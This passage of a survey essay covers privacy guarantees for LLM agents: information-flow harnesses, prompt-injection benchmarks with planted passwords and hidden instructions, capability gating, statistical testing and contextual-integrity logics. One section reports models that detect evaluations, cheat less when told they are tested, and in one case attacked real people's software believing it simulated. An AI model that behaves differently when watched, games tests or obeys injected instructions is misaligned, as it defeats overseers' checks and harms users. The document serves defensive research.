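The condition means that the two distributions could become identical if more of the runs finished. Suppose that for cancer the assistant sends a short email 60% of the time and a long one 30% of the time, and the interpreter stops the remaining 10% of runs. For a broken leg, it sends the short email 60% of the time and the long one 40% of the time. The condition holds because ω can assign 60% to the short email and 40% to the long one. It would fail if the assistant sent each email 50% of the time for a broken leg, because ω would have to assign at least 60% to the short email and 50% to the long one, which add up to more than 100%.

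When every run finishes, the condition requires the two distributions to be equal, which is the probabilistic noninterference defined earlier. Otherwise, their total variation distance can be at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing, which is 5 percentage points in the example. That allowance can be large enough for the employer to learn the diagnosis. If the interpreter stopped every run for cancer and none for a broken leg, the condition would still hold, but a missing email would indicate cancer. One run reveals little this way, but a program outside the tracked part can keep restarting the agent and collect a new hint each time.

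The proof uses a hypothetical second interpreter that skips a computation and substitutes an empty value as soon as the computation's label rises above what the observer may see. This interpreter never uses the diagnosis, so it gives the same distribution for cancer as for a broken leg. It also makes each visible result at least as likely as the real interpreter does, because a skipped computation cannot get stuck. Its distribution can therefore serve as ω.

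### Endorsement and the running program

Strict rules about untrusted data would stop the assistant from acting on anything in an email. LLMbda therefore has an explicit exception, endorsement, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. For example, when the insurer replies to Alice's claim, a program could ask a model in a separate conversation to classify the reply as "approved", "rejected" or "more information needed", and then endorse the answer. Someone who forged the reply could make the assistant pick the wrong category, but a choice among three carries at most 1.6 bits, too few to convey an instruction. Endorsements appear in the program's code, so a reviewer can find them all.

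A second theorem shows that the guarantee about confidential data holds for any observer, whatever the attacker writes in the untrusted data and however the program endorses it. Declassification is the same operation with the roles of the two kinds of label swapped, so it relaxes confidentiality and leaves the guarantee about trust intact.

Garby and colleagues wrote both the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. A third theorem shows that when the model's responses are drawn at random with the oracle's probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the distribution used in the noninterference theorems. The proof therefore covers the running program that calls the model as well as its design, which they believe is a first for an agent harness.

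The proof does not cover the small function that sends each prompt over the network. The theorems also assume that all tools and data sources are part of the program. Developers still have to label the sources correctly and put a check in each sensitive tool.

### The banking test

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks to see whether a useful agent could work under these rules. The agent asks the model for a plan in code, tests and repairs the code in a simulated bank, and then runs it on the real data. It uses a simulation because error messages from real runs would carry untrusted data into the next attempt. The plan may contain endorsements, but the model writes them before any outside data can influence it.

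The test ran every combination of 16 tasks and 9 attacks three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs under attack. Two attacks succeeded, both against GPT-5.2 on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent did what the user asked, and could have avoided the payment only by judging the new request suspicious. Without endorsement, the harness blocks this attack, but it also blocks the same task when the file has not been tampered with.

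The total of 1,296 overstates the evidence somewhat. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance is enough to defeat the attack. The other 47 test the labels. Even a perfect score on those 47 is statistically compatible with an attacker succeeding in up to about 8% of such cases.

The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

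| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | 75% | 65% |
| LLMbda agent without endorsement | not tested | 54% |
| CaMeL, rules switched off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, rules switched on | 38% | 38% |

With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only about half as many tasks as it did with them off. The LLMbda agent came close to CaMeL's performance without rules. This comparison is limited because the LLMbda agent enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, and because with 16 tasks the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

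Strict enforcement also made Girrens and Wang's system less useful. Turning on information-flow control lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside data.

### A theorem about every model

The noninterference theorem makes no assumption about how the oracle chooses its responses. It holds equally for a discreet model, a model that reveals every secret it sees, a generator of random text, and a model under an attacker's control. This makes the theorem useful for security, because nobody has to understand the model's weights to rely on it. It also means that the theorem is no evidence about the policy of the particular model Alice uses.

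The oracle's responses depend only on the current conversation, which might not be true of a real service. If a company's servers let a model remember other conversations, clearing the conversation would not remove the diagnosis.

The theorem constrains only what an observer learns about data hidden from that observer, and Alice's insurer may read her diagnosis. The insurance claim can state the diagnosis in one word, or it can add how far the cancer has spread and what Alice told her doctor about it. If all of this carries a label that lets the insurer read it, the harness will send either version, and the model chooses which one to write.

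Finer labels help when the record consists of separate fields, because the clinic can then let the insurer read the diagnosis but not the therapist's notes. They help much less with a doctor's letter that mentions both in one paragraph. Any extract a model makes from the letter inherits the letter's label, so the harness must either let the insurer read the whole letter or withhold even the diagnosis. Releasing only an extract requires declassification, and if a model picks the extract, what the insurer learns again depends on the model's judgment.

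Harnesses can instead limit the amount of information that passes. FIDES labels include the type of a value, so a rule can allow a yes-or-no answer but block free text. Costa and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the answer carries only one bit. The limit works well against injected instructions, which need many words, but poorly for a diagnosis, because the answer to "Does Alice have cancer?" also fits into one bit.

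Another option is to ask for approval. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which labels can only become stricter as an agent reads more, but an outside authority can approve one exact tool call that the labels would block. The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model, and the approval does not carry over to the next call. The paper reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. It describes its guarantee as authorized and audited release, not general noninterference. Whoever approves the insurance claim has to judge which flows are appropriate, in this case how much of the letter the insurer needs. The labels also cannot ensure that the claim is true. Even when the system restricts an isolated agent to a fixed set of answers, a compromised agent can still choose a permitted answer that is false.

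### When a review cannot replace the check

Checks before every tool call cost time and block useful work, so a developer may want to drop them for a tool that reviewers have found safe. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, show when this is unjustified. They start from a formal condition for noninterference. Let K be a skill, meaning a reusable package of instructions and code for an agent, and let c be the rest of the context, including anything an attacker has put there. Let E(K, c, s) be the distribution of everything that leaves the system when the secret is s and the model runs inside a given harness. The condition is

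d(E(K, c, s₀), E(K, c, s₁)) ≤ δ for every c, s₀ and s₁,

where d is the total variation distance. This is differential privacy with ε = 0, with any two values of the secret as neighbors. Because the distribution covers the exact bytes that leave the system, a paraphrased or encoded secret counts as much as one in plain words.

Suppose Alice's assistant uses a skill for writing to employers. The skill has instructions for how the model should write a message and code that sends whatever the model writes. In a safe version, the instructions contain a fixed template, while in a leaking version they direct the model to include a secret from its context. The code is identical, so someone reviewing only the code would reach the same conclusion about both versions.

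Li and colleagues consider a gate, a procedure that uses the verdict to decide whether to keep or drop the harness's check on an outgoing email. A gate is sound if it never drops a check when doing so would make the condition above fail for that email. Their theorem assumes that the review gives a safe version and a leaking version the same verdict, and that an attacker can produce a context in which the leaking version breaks the condition. Any sound gate that relies on this verdict alone must then keep the check for both versions. Such a gate makes the same decision for both, and dropping the check would let the leaking version break the condition.

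The first premise causes most of the difficulty. A reviewer who also reads the instructions could tell these two versions apart, and the theorem would no longer apply. But reviewing text is less reliable than analyzing code, and an attacker may find wording whose meaning an automated reviewer misses. If the code filled in a fixed template, an analysis of the code could be enough to justify dropping the check.

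PACE, the harness that Li and colleagues built, therefore decides whether to allow each tool call immediately before it runs, when the exact text, its known sources and the user's request are available. One check looks for paths by which protected or untrusted data could have reached the call, and another determines whether the user's request authorizes the call's effects. Li and colleagues use noninterference only as a standard for comparison and do not claim that PACE satisfies it for any value of δ. Their guarantees cover the flows that the harness represents. Its search for protected values can miss a secret that has been translated or paraphrased, and an observer can learn something from a refusal.

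In tests on AgentDojo with three models, the most successful type of attack worked 0% to 8% of the time against PACE and 48% to 100% of the time against undefended agents. PACE completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended agents. The tested version can restore some calls that the check on data paths had blocked, so the proofs do not cover everything it did. In the same tests, up to 36% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which had blocked every attack in Garby and colleagues' banking runs. A system's results evidently vary a great deal with the models, tasks and rules.

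### Gates inside one set of weights

A harness can keep Alice's record away from the model, but it cannot withhold what the model learned in training. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) tries to control access to such knowledge inside the weights. One model serves many users, and each user gets a profile that switches off parts of the computation. For example, a vetted chemist might use the full model, while an anonymous user gets a version with less knowledge of dangerous chemistry.

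A profile sets a level for each of many control points in the network, and a higher level makes more of the computation available. Profiles form a lattice, meaning any two have a greatest lower bound (the meet) and a least upper bound (the join). The meet takes the lower of the two levels at every control point, and the join takes the higher. A user subject to two restrictions gets the meet. Users who share their answers can together do at least as much as the most capable of them, so a guarantee against such groups has to hold at the join of their profiles.

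Vanagas and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used 84 control points with ten levels each, which gives 10⁸⁴ possible profiles. They searched for profiles that lowered the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity but preserved its other abilities, then tested the chosen profiles on questions not used in the search. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points and the perplexity on ordinary text relative to the full model. A negative drop means that accuracy improved.

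| Profile | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related school subjects | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| Against chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.10 |
| Against cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 1.12 |
| Meet of biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.18 |
| Meet of all three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.37 |
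| Drop needed to reach guessing | 40.1 | 22.8 | 16.6 | | |

These effects are small. Even the best profile removed less than half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the profile against biology lowered the chemistry score more than the biology score. The knowledge that the gates suppressed seems to be mostly gone rather than hidden, since a linear probe (a simple classifier that tries to read the answer from the model's internal state) lost accuracy about as fast as the model's own answers did.

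The meets kept the restrictions of the profiles they combined, and usually strengthened them. Vanagas and colleagues prove that meets must keep these restrictions if switching off more of the network never raises accuracy on the hazardous questions. That assumption does not strictly hold, since lowering a single control point raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. But on the held-out questions, no meet restored more than 2.4 points of the accuracy a profile had removed, so security composed approximately.

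Usefulness did not compose, and a small example shows why. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a harmless question higher than the wrong one by a margin of 1, and each of two profiles reduces this margin by 0.6. The answer is still right under either profile, where the margin is 0.4, but wrong under their meet, where it is −0.2. If every harmless question is like this one, neither profile alone lowers the model's accuracy, but their meet lowers it to zero, so no formula can predict the loss at the meet from the losses of the two profiles. A second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, showed a similar effect. No single profile changed its accuracy in subjects such as philosophy and law by more than 1.6 points, but the meet of all three lowered it by 17.1 points.

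Vanagas and colleagues count a subject as separated from a user when the model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions is close to guessing. Guessing among four options gives 25%, but a model that always answers 250 of 1,000 questions correctly and always misses the rest has the same average. An attacker who wants the answer to one of those 250 questions can still get it, and an attacker may also find a prompt that works better than the ones in the test. Differential privacy would limit the effect of the protected knowledge on the answer to every prompt, including the one that reveals the most. Vanagas and colleagues leave a worst-case guarantee of this kind as an open problem.

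## What tests can show about a privacy or noninterference bound

The proofs about harnesses do not show whether the model Alice uses keeps her diagnosis private when it has access to it. Without a comparable proof about the weights, a tester has to run the model on records that differ only in the diagnosis and compare the outputs.

### Paired runs

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) examines what such comparisons can show. The researchers wanted to know how Google used information about visitors to choose ads, but they could not read its code, reset the system or see all of its inputs. They proved that no analysis under these conditions can establish with certainty whether a system uses such information. If two visitor profiles receive different ads, Google may have used the profiles, but a system that ignores its inputs could have shown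 the same ads in the same order. If the ads are identical, the system may still react to an untested input.

Randomization makes the first of these errors unlikely. Noninterference means that the secret has no causal effect on the output, so Tschantz and colleagues look for an effect in the same way as scientists test a drug. For Alice's assistant, the steps are:

1. Write two versions of Alice's record that differ only in the diagnosis.
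2. Run the assistant ten times on each version, in random order.
3. Compute a number from each email, chosen in advance, such as 1 if it contains "for personal reasons" and 0 if it does not.
4. Compare the difference between the two groups with the difference for every other way of dividing the 20 emails into two groups of ten.

Suppose the phrase appears in eight of the cancer emails and two of the others. Of the 184,756 possible divisions, 2,126 put eight or more of the emails with the phrase in the cancer group. If the diagnosis had no effect, a result this lopsided would occur 1.2% of the time.

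This permutation test requires neither a theory of how the system works nor independent runs. The runs in the Google experiments were not independent, since a browser running alone received a greater variety of ads than one running alongside seven others. A hosted assistant may have similar problems if it remembers earlier conversations or if the company updates the model during the test. Randomizing the order of the runs prevents these disturbances from systematically favoring one diagnosis. A tester who downloads the weights can avoid most of these disturbances by starting every run from the same state.

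The test works with any number computed from the emails, such as their length or how often they use a phrase. If the diagnosis does not affect the distribution of emails, it cannot affect any of these numbers, so a difference in one is evidence against noninterference. A match in one number does not rule out differences in others, but a tester who tries 100 phrases at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the model leaks nothing.

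A tester who has the weights can also calculate the probability of a particular email under each diagnosis. If the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities exceeds ε, that email alone refutes a bound with δ = 0, without a statistical test.

### How many runs a test needs

Twenty runs can reveal only a large effect. Suppose the assistant mentions "personal reasons" in 50% of emails for one diagnosis and 53% for the other. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two rates. The number of runs needed for each diagnosis is about

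(1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate (the 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points (the 0.84) needs 7.85 × 0.499 / 0.0009, or about 4,350, runs per diagnosis. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling 50% from 50.5% takes about 157,000 runs per diagnosis.

Other tests look for a violation that should never happen, such as an email to the employer that names the diagnosis. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. Finding no violations in 3,000 runs therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1%, or 1,000 violations per million requests. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation. Both limits apply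 only to requests like the ones in the test.

The choice of test inputs can matter as much as their number. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues, 2015) describes tests of designs for a simple computer that tracks secret and public data. The testing tool generated random pairs of programs that differed only in secret numbers and checked whether the public results differed. One early counterexample stored a public number at an address given by a secret, so the number's position revealed the secret. The method found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs, but the time this took depended heavily on how the tool generated programs. Hriţcu and colleagues used testing to remove mistakes before attempting a proof, and then proved noninterference for their most complex design, which someone testing a language model usually cannot do.

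### Statistical model checking

A specification may compare several probabilities or events over time. For example, it may require that the chance of the assistant contacting the payroll office before the employer be the same for every diagnosis. Checking such a statement exhaustively requires a complete model of the system, and the computation required grows at least exponentially with the number of runs compared. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* instead samples runs and tests the statement as a hypothesis, with chosen limits on false positives and false negatives.

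The method decides after each sample whether to continue. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a phrase appears in 1% or 3% of emails. The test tracks how many times more likely the emails so far would be under the 3% rate than under the 1% rate. Each email with the phrase multiplies this ratio by 3, and each email without it multiplies the ratio by about 0.98. If the error limits are 5% for wrongly accepting the 3% rate and 20% for wrongly accepting the 1% rate, the test accepts 3% once the ratio reaches 16 and 1% once it falls to 0.21. The test would end after three emails if all of them contained the phrase, or after 77 if none did.

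Rates between 1% and 3% form an indifference region, where the tester accepts that the verdict may be wrong. For hyperproperties, the test must consider several rates at once, such as one for each diagnosis. The paper extends the indifference region to this case and reports correct answers in four case studies, including noninterference in a program with parallel parts.

This method is poorly suited to exact noninterference because any difference between the two rates, however small, violates the requirement. If the rates are 50% and 50.0001%, the model violates it, but detecting this would take about four trillion runs per diagnosis. A tester can refute exact equality but can confirm only a looser statement, such as that two particular rates differ by less than three percentage points.

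### Bounding ε from below

Paired runs can also show that a claimed ε is too small. Suppose the assistant writes 3,000 emails for each diagnosis, and the word "oncologist" appears in 60 of the cancer emails and none of the broken-leg emails. At 95% confidence, the word's true rate is at least 1.5% in cancer emails and at most 0.12% in broken-leg emails. The first bound is about 12 times the second, so with δ = 0 the true ε is at least 2.5, and a developer's claim that ε = 1 is almost certainly wrong.

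The number of runs limits how large a violation such a test can show. If the word appeared in all 3,000 cancer emails and no others, the true ε could be infinite, but the test would show only that ε is at least 6.7.

An upper limit on ε is much harder to get because the definition covers every set of outputs, every pair of secrets and every prompt. An email that never appeared in the test may have the largest ratio. With 1,000 possible diagnoses, 4,350 runs for each would require 4.35 million emails for a single prompt, and allowing for comparisons among 499,500 pairs would require more. A model that reveals the diagnosis only when the prompt contains a certain string of 20 random letters would pass almost any test that uses random prompts. Ruling out such behavior requires an argument about how the system works.

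### An audit of unlearning

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses this approach to test claims that an algorithm has removed the influence of training data. Certified unlearning borrows its definition from differential privacy. It requires the distribution of models after unlearning to be within ε and δ of the distribution a reference algorithm would produce from the retained data alone.

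In each run of the audit on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, a random half of 4,500 candidate photographs goes into the training data. The algorithm trains a model and then unlearns those photographs. The auditor sees only the resulting model and guesses, for the 3,000 candidates it is surest about, which were unlearned and which were never in the training data. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be no better than chance. The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε at 95% confidence, for claims with δ = 0.

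The audit makes thousands of guesses in each run, so it can demonstrate much larger violations than a comparison of two versions can. That comparison could not show an ε above about 10.2, even with 200,000 trials.

The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method that adjusts the weights using the curvature of the loss function. Its proof assumes a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks do not have. Two methods without proofs also did badly, with bounds of 81.5 for continued training on the retained photographs and 79.5 for training the model to do worse on the deleted ones. However, the second method's bound was only 0.17 on a model of Shakespeare's text, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

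For a method called model clipping, whose proof does apply to neural networks, the audit found a lower bound near zero, even when the researchers set the permitted ε to 100,000. This is consistent with the proof but does not show that the true ε is near zero. The proven bound may be too loose, or the audit may be too weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues then tried problems that are easier to analyze. In one, the guarantee was ε = 10 and the measured lower bound was 2.5. That gap was much smaller than for model clipping, but the audit still could not determine ε.

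The auditor has to repeat training and unlearning many times because the guarantee concerns an algorithm. Testing a policy takes less compute, since the weights stay fixed and the tester only has to sample more outputs.

### AgentSecBench

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, apply paired runs to agents that read both instructions and untrusted data. Their definition resembles noninterference with declassification. Let O be data that an attacker has influenced, and let O₀ be a harmless version. L(O) is the information that the agent may use, and Bad is a forbidden event, such as disclosing a secret. The requirement is

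|Pr[Bad | O] − Pr[Bad | O₀]| ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀).

Here ε limits the difference between two probabilities, not the logarithm of their ratio. The condition also covers only one kind of event, whereas noninterference covers everything the observer can see.

The benchmark plants markers so that Bad is easy to check. In the first game, the user asks about one customer's records, and the agent also receives another customer's record containing a password, such as BETA_CANARY_0000, and an instruction to reveal it. In the second, a document that the agent has to summarize contains a hidden instruction. In the third, the attack is meant to make the agent choose a forbidden tool. Each game has eight attacks, each paired with a harmless version. Testing two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, under six defense settings, including no defense, takes 576 runs.

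The table gives the number of successful attacks for both models together.

| Defense | All games (of 48) | Password game (of 16) | Password removed from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3 | No |
| Markers around untrusted text | 21 | 9 | No |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 2 | 2 | No |
| Removal of forbidden tools | 3 | 3 | No |
| Removal of other customers' secrets | 16 | 0 | Yes |
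| All of these combined | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The model disclosed the password in nine of 16 attacks when markers labeled the text as data, compared with three of 16 with no defense. That difference could still be chance (p-value of about 0.07). For the defenses with no disclosures, the run counts alone are also weak evidence, since zero successes in 16 attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to 17%.

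Alpay and Alpay record whether a defense removed the marker before the model ran. Even without a defense, the two models never obeyed the instruction hidden in the document, though they could see it in all 16 attacks. That result depends on how these two models behaved. The zero is easier to explain when the harness removed the passwords, because a model can reproduce a password it has not seen only by guessing it.

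They express the difference in a formula. If q is the probability that the secret stays visible, the total risk is

q · p_open + (1 − q) · p_closed,

where p_open and p_closed are the probabilities of a violation with and without the secret in view. Suppose a harness fails to remove Alice's diagnosis from 2% of prompts, and the model reveals it in 40% of those. If it never guesses the diagnosis otherwise, the risk is 0.8%. The developer can lower q by repairing ordinary code, whereas p_open depends on the model and may change with every new version.

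The planted markers make scoring reliable but miss other leaks. An agent passes if it paraphrases a secret, or if it writes "for personal reasons" only when the diagnosis is psychiatric. Alpay and Alpay therefore treat a disclosed marker as proof of a violation, and the absence of one as showing only that the agent resisted that particular test.

### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found this assumption harder to defend for recent models. Its report on tests before release, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings,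 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it or act on it. But if 96% of 3,000 clean runs were uninformative about real use, only 120 would still count, and the limit on the violation rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%.

Paired runs can measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes recognizing a test from behaving differently because of it, and criticizes Anthropic for reporting much more about the first than the second. Behaving the same whether or not there is a test is a form of noninterference in which the protected input is whether the model is being tested.

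peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a small experiment of this kind on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line, which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, lowered the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment also varies only what the prompt states about testing, because no tester can observe a run that is not, in fact, part of the test.

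A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a clean result much more than it weakens an observed violation. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

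More realistic tests can reduce the problem. AISI adapted existing software into a simulated workplace for coding agents, where models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than in the original. It also ran summaries of real, anonymized tasks through the simulation to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion with other causes. A tester of Alice's assistant could similarly replay real requests with the diagnosis swapped. But a record that lists a broken leg next to chemotherapy drugs would look like a test, so the tester would have to change the drugs as well. The experiment would then measure the combined effect of both changes.

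## Contextual integrity as a specification, and where its norms come from

Paired runs can show that a message depends on Alice's diagnosis, but not whether it should. Her insurance claim has to depend on it, while the email to her employer must not. Contextual integrity distinguishes the two cases by the norms that apply to each, and computer scientists have written several versions of the theory in formal logic. These versions make a norm precise only after somebody has supplied it, so the specification depends heavily on who supplies the norms and how.

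### Permitting and restricting norms

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, formalized "some aspects" of the theory. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) summarizes the model. Agents hold roles, such as patient or doctor, and send each other messages containing information about someone. A trace records these messages, along with each agent's roles and knowledge at every step. The norms are formulas in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "at some time in the past" and "since" to ordinary logic.

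A permitting norm states that an agent may send a message if some condition holds. A restricting norm states that an agent may send it only if some condition holds. A message is allowed if it satisfies at least one permitting norm P and every restricting norm R:

allowed = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (R₁ and R₂ and …).

The specification is that, at all times, agents send only allowed messages.

Nissim and Wood (2018), in *Is privacy privacy?*, give an example close to Alice's: a doctor may tell a patient's insurer about her condition but not her employer. Let q be the person the information is about and t its type. Two norms for Alice's assistant could then be:

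- Insurer (permitting): the recipient is q's health insurer, t is a diagnosis, and the purpose is to settle q's claim.
- Employer (restricting): if the recipient is q's employer and t is health information, then q has consented and has not withdrawn consent since.

The insurance claim satisfies the permitting norm, and the restricting norm does not apply because the recipient is not an employer. An email that gives the employer Alice's diagnosis fails both parts of the rule, because no permitting norm covers it and she has not consented. Her consent would satisfy the restricting norm, but the email would still need a permitting norm, such as one that covers anything a person asks to share about herself. The dates also need a permitting norm.

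An assistant that never sends anything also satisfies these norms, since they only limit what it sends. The logic can also express norms that require messages. US health law, for example, gives a clinic a fixed time, typically 30 days, to answer a patient's request for her records. A developer who wants the claim filed would have to add a norm that requires the assistant to send it. For the same reason, *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* uses a metric that covers both withholding information when norms forbid sharing it and sharing it when they permit it.

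Norms of this kind are trace properties, so they are easier to check than noninterference, but the result depends on what counts as a message containing a diagnosis. Taken literally, an email that says "for personal reasons" contains no diagnosis, so it would pass even if the assistant used that phrase only for psychiatric diagnoses.

Standard temporal logic also assumes that a system either satisfies a property or does not, whereas the safety of language-model agents is probabilistic, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A model that samples its outputs may send the right email a thousand times and then a forbidden one. A specification of its policy would therefore need both the norm and a limit on how often the model may break it.

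### Two US laws as formulas

*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) extended this logic to cover purposes, beliefs and deadlines. It then encoded the rules on transmitting information in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial data. The encoding fills about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations.

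The two laws have opposite defaults. The HIPAA encoding has 58 permitting norms, seven restricting norms and 19 exceptions, and it allows a disclosure only if a permitting norm covers it. The GLBA encoding has five restricting norms and ten exceptions, and it allows any disclosure that no restricting norm forbids. These defaults determine whether a kind of disclosure that lawmakers never considered is allowed.

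Writing the formulas exposed a loophole in GLBA. When a bank gives customer data to an outside company, that company may pass the data on only to recipients the bank could lawfully have sent it to directly. But the clause covers only companies that got the data from a bank, so a second company that got it from the first isn't restricted. DeYoung and colleagues wrote a corrected formula that traces the data back to the bank through any number of companies.

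They also found HIPAA unclear about whether the purpose of a disclosure limits how the recipient may later use the information. Likewise, if Alice's insurer receives her diagnosis to settle a claim, the norm above doesn't specify whether the insurer may later use it to set her premium.

Computers can enforce only part of these encodings on their own. All but one of the clauses depend on whether a message contains a certain type of information, which DeYoung and colleagues left to human judgment. Nearly all the HIPAA clauses also depend on someone's purpose or belief, such as one that lets a hospital report a death to the police if it suspects a crime. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and eight of the 15 GLBA clauses needed no human review of individual disclosures. Datta and colleagues describe a program that marks each condition as true, false or unknown,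 checks as much as it can, and returns the rest as a shorter formula for human auditors.

A language model can now judge whether an email reveals a diagnosis, but the check is only as reliable as the model. The definitions in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also depend on such judgments. An agent's action is secure in its context if it has four properties, one of which concerns whether its objective is authorized. "Oracle functions" supply the judgments, so the definition is exact only if someone can build those functions.

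### A place for ε in the norm

*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) combines the two theories in one formalism. It defines a context by its purposes, roles, types of information, norms and transmission principles. It adds a sixth parameter to the usual five in a norm, the transmission property, which describes what an algorithm does to the data during transmission, such as randomized response with ε = 1/2.

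Contextual integrity and differential privacy each supply something the other lacks. Contextual integrity's five-parameter norms describe a flow as the complete transfer of one person's data, so they do not fit a statistic or a model computed from many people's records. Differential privacy covers these cases but gives no guidance on choosing ε. Early theoretical work suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, practitioners now prefer 1 to 8, and Apple faced a backlash when it was suspected of using 42.

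With the sixth parameter, a norm could bar Alice's employer from receiving her diagnosis but let it receive a count of employees with cancer, with noise added for ε = 0.5. The parameter could also specify a bound on the assistant's policy. The norm for the email would require ε = 0 when only the diagnosis changes and the dates stay fixed, while the norm for the claim would set no limit.

The formalism has a place for ε but no formula for calculating it. Benthall and Cummings expect the context to guide the choice of ε, and they use the US census as a case study. They acknowledge that social expectations about differential privacy have not settled, partly because many people do not understand how it works. A survey of people who have never heard of ε is unlikely to reveal a norm for setting it.

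### Duties and knowledge

Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, start from rights instead of messages. Their logic combines four kinds of statement about a fact φ:

- K_b φ: b knows φ.
- E_b φ: b sees to it that φ holds.
- O_b→a φ: b has a duty toward a that φ holds.
- □φ and ◇φ: φ is necessary, and φ is possible.

Having access to a fact means being able to know it, written ◇K_b φ. Several of the formulas cover people who cannot keep a secret from everyone, such as someone who depends on a helper. One of them is

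□(□◇K_b φ → ◇E_a O_b→a ¬E_b ◇K_c φ).

If b unavoidably has access to φ, then a must be able to put b under a duty not to give c access. Alice's assistant is in the position of b, the helper, because it has her record open. If φ is her diagnosis and c is her employer, then under the formula Alice can forbid the assistant to tell her employer the diagnosis. In another version, she can forbid it to raise the diagnosis with her, which would rule out unrequested remarks about her lymphoma.

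This logic can express who owes a duty to whom and who can change it, which a list of allowed messages cannot. But Markovich and colleagues deliberately leave out the details of context, and they prove no general results about the logic. The logic also treats knowledge as all or nothing. An employer who infers from a six-week absence that there is a 61% chance Alice has cancer does not know that she has it, so the formula would not count the email as giving access.

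All these versions take the roles, the types of information and the norms or duties as inputs. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) states that contextual integrity judges a flow against an established norm and does not determine what the norm should be. Even HIPAA may not settle which nurse in a clinic should see which patient's chart. DeYoung and colleagues likewise warn that they use "norm" for a legal clause written as a formula, whether or not it captures an appropriate social norm.

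### Four tenets and nine studies

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that researchers on language models use the five parameters of contextual integrity but leave out most of the theory. They condense the theory into four tenets and check nine studies against them.

| Tenet | Studies that follow it | Common departure |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 | Counting leaks of sensitive data |
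| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 of 9 | Using laws or survey answers as the norms |
| Five parameters define a flow | 7 of 9 | Leaving some of them out |
| An ethical review assesses whether norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 | Taking the chosen rules as correct |

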